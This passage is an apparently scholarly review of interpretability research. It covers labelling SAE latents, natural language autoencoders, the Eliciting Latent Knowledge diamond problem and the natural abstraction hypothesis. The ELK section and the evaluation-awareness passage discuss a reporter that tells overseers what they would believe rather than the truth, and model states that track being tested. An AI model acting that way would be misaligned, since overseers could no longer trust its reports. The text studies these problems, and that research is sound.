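*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to images by dividing each one into a four-by-four grid and having a model caption every square. A language model inferred a latent's concept from five images that strongly activated it, then predicted the latent's activations on five more such images and five random ones. Across 27 combinations of SAE, image network and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setting, shuffling the captions reduced the correlation to about zero, so the predictions there depended on what the images showed.

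They also gave a simplified version of the task to 16 people, using two latents that respond to branches and water. The people's predictions were less accurate than the model's, but the people and the model tended to do well on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62. That correlation is based on only 14 images, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Low scores are also ambiguous, because the captions may omit what a latent detects.

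### Labels that fit only the strongest cases

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of 100,000 passages. The 50 passages that activate it most strongly are all about tennis, so a researcher labels it "tennis". Of the 100,000 passages, 250 are about tennis, and the latent fires on 200 of them. Its other 800 activations are weaker and mostly occur on passages about other ball games.

The label's precision is the share of passages fitting the label on which the latent fires, here 200 of 250. Its recall is the share of the latent's activations that the label covers, here 200 of 1,000. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

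F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Label | Passages that fit | Latent fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tennis" | 250 | 200 | 80% | 20% | 0.32 | 99.15% |
| "Ball games" | 1,600 | 900 | 56% | 90% | 0.69 | 99.20% |

The last column shows why overall accuracy is a poor test. The latent is inactive on 99 per cent of passages, so almost any narrow label predicts it correctly most of the time. Testing on a mix of the strongest passages and random ones would not reveal the problem either, because "tennis" fits all of the strongest passages and very few of the random ones, but misses the weaker activations in between.

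*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports a case of narrow labels. Descriptions based on example texts made to match each latent's direction covered only 38 per cent of new passages on which the latent fired. A comparison set of descriptions covered 71 per cent, but it also covered more of the passages on which the latent did not fire.

Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a latent labelled as instructions for web development in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. Texts that a model wrote from this label did not activate the latent, while texts written from a narrower label about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Writing new texts from a label, as Tigges and colleagues also did for neurons, is a good check on precision but not on recall. In *SAGE* (2025), an AI agent labels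 a latent by proposing several explanations, testing them and revising them.

Even a careful label may hold only for the dataset it came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues searched several datasets for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the theme differed between datasets. The same was true for combinations of neurons. One cause is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English. Another is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to resemble one another even if the direction has no simple meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommended testing any label on several datasets.

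### Tests against people's annotations

A researcher can also start from concepts that people have marked in the data. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues did this with a method called network dissection, which compares the part of an image where a unit is most active with the region people have marked as, say, a wheel. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover.

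Freiesleben finds the results unimpressive. The method counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and even the best examples in the original paper reached only about 0.30. Coarse activation maps cannot follow an object's outline closely, which partly explains the low scores, but 0.04 is still a very low threshold. In the network with the clearest units, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

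In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents with annotations of whole images. One dataset labels bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and the other labels everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. For each concept, they found the latent whose firing gave the highest F1 score. They then built groups of up to three latents, adding each one to cover cases the others missed, and counted a group as active if any member fired.

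Groups of latents matched the concepts better than single latents did in all four SAE designs. With a limit of 20 latents per group, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. In one SAE trained on the everyday scenes, groups of up to ten latents chosen to complement each other scored 0.34 above an untrained SAE, while combining the ten best individual matches scored only 0.08 above it. Every SAE scored well below a linear probe trained on the same concepts, so the networks carry information about these concepts that the latents do not isolate.

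A latent may match a concept only because it responds to something that usually appears with that concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object is removed. A latent that matches the altered concept should switch on or off between the two pictures. Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to these edits. One latent that matched "sports ball" fired strongly on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball.

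The edits also switched latents for attributes that should have stayed the same, in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. A rate of one in five matters when someone wants to change a single attribute, though Klotz and colleagues regard both rates as low. Roughly a tenth of the bird pairs that passed an automatic check had flawed edits, which may explain some of the unwanted changes.

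Annotations also cover only the concepts that somebody thought to mark. Li wanted to test whether latents with the same effect in two SAEs also have the same name, but could name too few latents from the available object annotations.

### Describing whole activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that turns a whole activation vector into a few short paragraphs instead of labelling features one at a time. The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of the vector, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as it does for an SAE, but the intermediate representation is ordinary text rather than a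 list of latents.

This objective does not require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both parts on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. The final versions for three Claude models captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the vectors.

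They checked the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model compared claims about the input text with the text itself. Many were false, and the rate did not fall during training. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage did not mention.
- Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction. The reconstructor must therefore rely mostly on their ordinary meaning, not on a hidden code in the wording.
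- Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The change of rhyme succeeded about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right vector. A passport number identifies a traveller without describing her, and a false description can identify a vector if the reconstructor has learned to associate the two. They accept that the editing experiments show a causal connection, but not that the state has the content the description attributes to it. Comparing the description with the input text doesn't answer this objection,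 because it cannot check claims about the model's own reasoning.

Results from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, support both sides. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself, so the descriptions contained true information that the model did not give when asked directly. But scores on the period of a book, and on naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, peaked early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. This would be expected if identifying a vector and describing it usefully are different goals.

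Bazzani and Mossing also added a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding truth throughout training made them vague.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Sometimes a feature is finer or coarser than any single word. One group of latents that Klotz and colleagues matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts, so it seems to track orange plumage anywhere on the bird. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has a category for features with a consistent meaning that is hard to put into one word. A phrase can often describe such features more accurately.

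A feature may instead only partly overlap with the human concept. A latent for tennis scenes would fire on an empty court, which contains no ball, and miss a football, so neither "sports ball" nor a narrower kind of ball describes it. People have the concept of tennis, so they can give this latent a better label, but for other features the only accurate description might be a list of exceptions.

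A feature can also fire in the same cases as a concept but play a different role. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and that more realistic prompts tended to reduce these mentions. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. A belief about being tested might change whether a model follows a harmful instruction, while a sensitivity to artificial prompts might change only its style. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by predicting when the feature fires. They would have to examine what later layers do with it on varied tasks, because one of Boge's concept proxies could be mistaken for the concept on familiar ones.

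Finally, a feature may match no human concept. The best-known evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph in this way so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled the photograph with that class. Most of the resulting labels look wrong to a person, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog.

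They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. On a standard dataset with ten classes, it was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. The random labels were unrelated to the visible objects, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs. In a stricter version, they gave every dog the same wrong label, and did the same for each of the other classes, so a network that learned from the visible objects would mislabel ordinary photographs. The new network was still right 43.7 per cent of the time.

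This is strong evidence that photographs contain predictive patterns that people do not use. Freiesleben gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which people may ignore because other cues are easier to see from a distance. It is an open question whether people could learn to understand such patterns. The set of human concepts also changes over time. For example, nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago.

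### Teaching people a network's concepts

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to transfer concepts from a network to people. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the moves it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept those that another network could learn from example positions and that seemed to be missing from human play.

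Four leading grandmasters each solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first, though the gains varied widely. This suggests that experts can learn something from a network's internal directions without a verbal definition. But because all four had studied AlphaZero's moves, they may have improved by getting used to its style of play rather than by learning particular concepts.

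Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words for such concepts. A useful word would be precise enough to pick out what the network represents, but general enough to use in many situations. New words could also teach a model exactly what people mean.

One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's starting vector, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training examples include responses that fit the concept the word is meant to represent and responses that do not. In the first trials, one new word controlled the length of answers and another made repeated answers more varied.

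In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for flattery, incorrect answers and other concepts, then asked the model to define them. To test a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions contained what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that affect the model the same way as the new word but seem to people unrelated to the concept. One was "lack", which made answers shorter.

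These trials show that a new word can control a model and that the model can sometimes define it usefully. They are weaker evidence that new words can teach people unfamiliar concepts, because people already understand answer length, flattery and incorrect answers.

### Human-like structure, and human disagreement

A network might arrange its concepts in a human-like way even if few of its individual features have good labels. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained only on text. They gave it descriptions of objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it name the object. With 24 examples in the prompt, it gave the expected word 89 per cent of the time. They used the activation vector for each description as the model's representation of the concept.

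Similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar two concepts are, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors. The vectors also sorted objects into human categories with 91 per cent accuracy. They predicted ratings of properties such as an animal's speed or size, with correlations above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and property.

The model did worse at choosing the odd one out of three objects. It agreed with people 52.4 per cent of the time, a little over halfway between the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing and the 67.7 per cent ceiling set by how often people agree with each other. It had most trouble when people's choices depended on colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text alone.

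This is good evidence that the model arranges everyday concepts in a similar way to humans. It doesn't show which directions represent the concepts, and Xu and colleagues note that the model may not use these vectors when it writes ordinary text.

The ceiling also shows that people often disagree about which objects belong together. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti et al., 2023) estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings across people, who tend to overestimate how many others share theirs. Freiesleben's definition of a human concept allows for this because it requires only one person to use the concept. A feature could therefore match one person's concept of a penguin but not another's. A fair test would compare the mismatch between a network and a person with the mismatch between two people.

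### Finding the diamond

Labels matter most when people cannot check the facts for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One of its networks, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any series of actions, and the system chooses actions that lead to a good forecast. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may have to represent the theft to forecast the video correctly, but the forecast will still appear to show the diamond in place.

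One could train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for training only when they can tell what happened. Two different reporters would do equally well on those training examples. One would translate the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer, while the other would predict what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would differ only when the video misleads the person, and those are the cases where people need the reporter.

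The problem resembles that of the huskies that always stood in snow. A photograph of a husky without snow could show whether a feature responds to the dog or to the snow, but here nobody may be able to supply a comparable example. Rewarding a natural language autoencoder for claims that a judge can verify has a similar limit, because a false description that looks true to the judge earns the same reward as a true one.

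The predictor may also represent the world using different concepts from ours. People think of the diamond as a single object that persists over time, but the predictor might track individual atoms, or quantities that people have no names for. "The diamond is still there" would then correspond to a complicated function of many activations, rather than to any single neuron, direction or latent. Finding that function is the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to represent the world.

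Preferring simple reporters does not reliably select one that translates the predictor's knowledge correctly. The more the predictor's concepts differ from human ones, the more complicated a correct translation becomes. Imitating a person's beliefs does not get harder in the same way, so a reporter that does this could be simpler than a correct one. Allowing more complicated reporters is also risky, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any algorithm to a network.

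Some questions about the diamond may have no definite answer, for example if someone gradually replaces its atoms with others. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask only for a reporter that answers unambiguous questions correctly, but they found no method that achieves even this in every case they could imagine.

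## Why different learners might arrive at the same concepts

Many researchers expect the concepts of separately trained networks, and of networks and people, to match at least in part. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Different learners face the same world.
2. The world contains summaries on which many separate observations agree. For example, thermometers in different corners of a room show about the same temperature.
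3. Learners that predict well come to encode those summaries.
4. They encode them in units that someone else can recover, such as directions.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gave the argument an ambitious form that makes three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
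- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but you need only the gear's angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth's explanation is that noise and chaos wipe out most other information. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, even a slight uncertainty about their positions grows until nobody can say where any of them is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so a learner can use only these to predict the distant future of the box.

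Philosophers have long debated a similar idea, that of natural kinds, which are categories that reflect real structure in the world instead of human convention. Gold is a standard example. In *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review and critique of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) compare the hypothesis to the view that natural kinds exist. They point out that cars are probably natural abstractions in the same way as trees, whereas philosophers disagree about whether things people make can be natural kinds. The forum post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses dogs as an example of a kind. The concept of a dog summarises what one can learn from some dogs that also applies to others, and leaves out the details of any particular dog.

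### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of the argument mathematically precise. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable here is any quantity in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly, and has nothing to do with the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions:

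- **Mediation:** given the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. If someone knows the temperature of a gas, the molecules in one part of the container tell her almost nothing more about those in a distant part.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent variable, and so is X₂. Either part of the gas is enough to work out the temperature.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. Their central theorem is that if one variable M mediates and another variable R is redundant, then R is a function of M. When the conditions hold exactly and R has separate possible values, the proof takes only a few lines. Redundancy means that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Fix any value m of M. Given m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. For any value r,

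P(R = r | m) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | m) × P(f₂(X₂) = r | m) = P(R = r | m)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given m, R therefore has one value with certainty, which makes it a function of M.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's variable, whichever mediating variable Bob uses. If both agents use natural latents, each variable is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, because each trivially mediates. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if it is redundant. Natural latents are therefore the only mediating variables that Alice can be sure of translating into Bob's.

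### A coin thrown 2,000 times

Redundancy is usually only approximate. Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly, because the batches are independent once it is known. But the two batches rarely give the same estimate of the bias. A fair coin might land heads 512 times in the first batch and 489 in the second, although coarser summaries of the batches agree more often.

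| Summary of a batch | How often the two batches agree |
|---|---|
| Exact number of heads | 3% |
| Share of heads, to the nearest tenth | 86% |
| Which side came up more often | 98% |

Wentworth and Lorell work through the last of these summaries. They calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where an even chance would be 1 bit. If R is calculated from X₁, the theorem becomes

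H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂).

The first term on the right measures how far M falls short of mediation, and the second measures how far R falls short of redundancy. For the coin, these terms are 0 and 0.058, so anyone who knows the bias has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins close to fair. The same limit applies to any other variable that makes the batches independent, even one that looks nothing like a bias.

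### Whether learners share a world

People and image networks both have to recognize trees and dogs, but from different data. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, not on reality itself. Photographs mostly show what people chose to photograph, and text is already divided into human words. A language model may have a concept of justice because people write about justice, rather than because every good predictor needs one.

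This is another reason to expect today's networks to match people, but it makes their agreement with people weaker evidence about networks that learn from other sources. AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, is one of the few informative cases. Chan and colleagues cite the human chess concepts found in AlphaZero as evidence of convergence, but AlphaZero also seemed to have concepts missing from human play.

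Learners are more likely to share some concepts than others. The forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) predicts that aliens subject to the same physics would discover arithmetic and geometry. If they were also about our size and acted in similar surroundings, they would probably have concepts like "container" and "obstacle". They would be more likely to have "apple", "money" and "promise" if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

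The hypothesis can also be true if learners don't have all the same concepts. In a discussion of his original post, Wentworth gives the example of people on a tropical island who have never seen snow and have no concept of it. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. He thinks this is why people can learn a word from a few examples. But people's concepts of common animals differ greatly, as described in the previous section, and this counts against a strong version of his claim.

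### Whether the world contains the summaries

Whether a summary is redundant depends on how one divides the data. The coin's bias is approximately redundant across two batches of 1,000 throws, but not across 2,000 single throws, because one throw provides little evidence about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on the division.

Chan and colleagues consider this a serious gap, and illustrate it with the positions of two particles. In a simple version of their example, the particles are at s + e and s − e, where s is either 1 or −1 and e is a small, independent random number. Each position reveals s, so s is redundant. Physicists describe particles this way, but they also use the centre of mass, which here is s, and the distance between the particles, which depends only on e. These two numbers are independent, so the second description has no redundancy.

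Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world. He considered a variable that mixes the states of five distant places an unreasonable choice. One of the critics answered that the centre of mass of many particles also mixes distant places, yet is a reasonable variable. Locality probably settles the division in simple cases, such as two distant parts of a gas. It is much less clear how to divide a language model's training text, where a pronoun may depend on a name several pages earlier.

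Some useful concepts are also not redundant under any obvious division into parts. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* asked how the theory handles information that exists only in several parts taken together. XOR is the simplest case. If two inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing one gives no information about whether they are equal, but a network must determine this to compute XOR. The theory may explain why learners share concepts like temperature but not why they would share this one.

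Social concepts are difficult for another reason. A reader responding to Wentworth's 2021 post argued that a concept can be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree more plausibly meets this condition than the concept of justice, which probably also depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history. The reader added that a concept can become natural if enough influential people use it, because others then need it to predict what those people will do. Wentworth agreed. On this view, learning people's concept of justice would help a network that predicts people, but not one that predicts only the weather.

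Chan and colleagues also objected that the theorems available in 2023 mostly concerned infinite distances. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing beside it but makes no difference in another galaxy, so considering only the information that survives at infinite distance could exclude most everyday concepts. Wentworth accepted this objection. The later work on natural latents largely answers it by giving limits on the error for finite cases like the coin. But that work does not show that natural latents are common or that they are short summaries, and Wentworth conceded that he had been too confident that they are short.

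### Whether good predictors encode the summaries

The theorem applies only if Bob's model contains a variable that mediates between the observations, and ordinary training doesn't require that. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why learners might represent natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it would suit a system that can pass only a limited amount of information from one stage to the next. It also contains everything each observation reveals on its own, so it would suit a system that has to cope with a faulty or missing input. These reasons are plausible, but they don't prove that learners represent natural latents. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that no theorem showed that training, or any other kind of selection, leads learners to the same abstractions.

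Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the agents' predictions agree exactly, which is not true even of language models that differ only in their random seeds. The published error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for imperfect agreement.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker view based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but octopuses, which have no spine, hunt in the same sea with very different bodies. Similarly, learners may share concepts because they have similar data, goals and designs, and may stop sharing them when one of these changes.

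The post's main example is work by Fort and a colleague on image classifiers. Adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways people barely notice, easily fool ordinary classifiers. The researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could understand. Turning a cloud into a mountain, for instance, meant adding a dark outline so that the white areas looked like snow. The ordinary classifiers' concepts therefore agreed with human ones on typical photographs but not in general, and the new classifiers' closer match depended on their design as well as the data.

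Both hypotheses predict that similar networks will agree, so such agreement doesn't favor either one. Most of the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis is of this kind. A better test would compare learners with different designs and goals in the same environment. The hypotheses would differ less if the only pressures that mattered were to predict well and to save time and memory, since almost every learner faces those.

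Goals and tools affect human concepts too. While sailing between two islands, a traditional Polynesian navigator imagines a third and tracks its position relative to the stars. In the same discussion of Wentworth's post, a reader recounts that some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes did not exist. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. The two groups had similar brains and sailed the same seas, and both methods got them to their destinations.

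Another reader therefore distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. The success of science shows that short summaries are useful, but not that there is only one good set of them. Even with a modest number of useful sets, researchers would still have to work out which one a network uses.

### Whether the units are recoverable

Both kinds of navigator need information about where the boat is, but this did not make their concepts easy to translate. Similarly, the theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is some function of Bob's, but does not limit how complicated the function is. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles data without losing any information. It is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo.

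In an even simpler example, from the proof of the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable. If X₁ and X₂ are photographs of two different dogs, his "concept" is just the first photograph. It determines any natural latent the two photographs share, as the theorem requires, although Bob has done nothing to extract that latent. A network that merely copied its input would also meet this requirement. To show that a network has the concept in a useful form, researchers still need the tests of use described earlier, with limits on how flexible a translation they allow.

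The theorem also doesn't identify individual concepts. Suppose that separate patches of a gear all reveal both its speed of rotation, v, and its temperature, t. The pair (v, t) is then a natural latent, but so is (v + t, v − t), because it contains the same information. People think of speed and temperature as separate concepts, but the two conditions don't favour them over the mixtures. Chan and colleagues made this point about the earlier theory, which described all the redundant information at once but not how it divides into parts. Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are discrete therefore needs other support.

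Other theorems do restrict the translation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that trains a network to give related observations similar vectors while keeping the overall distribution of vectors close to a bell curve. The paper proves that, in a certain class of simple worlds, the network recovers the world's true variables up to a linear map. Within that class, the guarantee holds only if the true variables follow a bell curve. This is a much stronger result about encoding than the theorem on natural latents, because a linear probe could then read the variables, although the linear map can still mix variables such as speed and temperature.

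Wentworth agreed that the early results ignored encoding, and said in 2023 that it had become his main focus. In a later review of the critique, one of its authors stood by the objections. By then the two sides disagreed more about how much of the theory was already in place than about which gaps existed.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

People might be unable to understand a network's concepts even if the network stores them in recoverable units. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls a concept alien if it affects what a network does but nobody could ever translate it into human terms. A concept that people lack today but could learn with effort is not alien.

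Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that alien concepts matter little or not at all, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form, most of it. They consider at least the weak form necessary for mechanistic interpretability, because researchers cannot explain a network to people if most of its important concepts are beyond human understanding. They leave arguments for the principle to future work.

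The principle is based on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can similarly understand any other mind of its class, given enough time, good explanations and tools to extend its memory. The natural abstraction hypothesis would also support the principle. Chan and colleagues read it as implying that general-purpose learners such as people can learn any natural abstraction that isn't too complex for them.

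One reason to doubt the principle is that Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the complexity class. If the class contained only the intelligences that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. If it contained every possible intelligence, the principle would rest on the analogy alone. The analogy is also weak, because simulating something is not the same as understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand and still not know why it gave its answer.

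A correct explanation may also be too long for anyone to take in. Wentworth discusses one example, the statistical pattern shared by the DNA of different trees. No one can hold the whole pattern in mind, but biologists can refer to it, estimate parts of it and reason about its properties. This suggests that people can partly understand a concept that is too large to grasp in full. Partial understanding would help less if they had to check every step of a network's reasoning.

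The weak form could be true even if people could not explain a network's most harmful actions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring the "most" in the weak form by the share of variation in behaviour that people can explain. If the harmful actions came from an alien concept that the network used once in a million answers, that concept would barely affect the share.

But some interpretability research can succeed even if the principle is false. Researchers read and edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board without understanding everything else the network did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument applies to the more ambitious goal of explaining most of a network.

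There is little direct evidence on the principle, and the best of it comes from attempts to teach people a network's concepts. The study of grandmasters and AlphaZero covered only concepts that another network could learn from examples. A fairer test would select concepts by how much they affect a network's behaviour, whether or not they seem teachable. It would then measure how many of them people can learn well enough to predict what the network does in unfamiliar situations.
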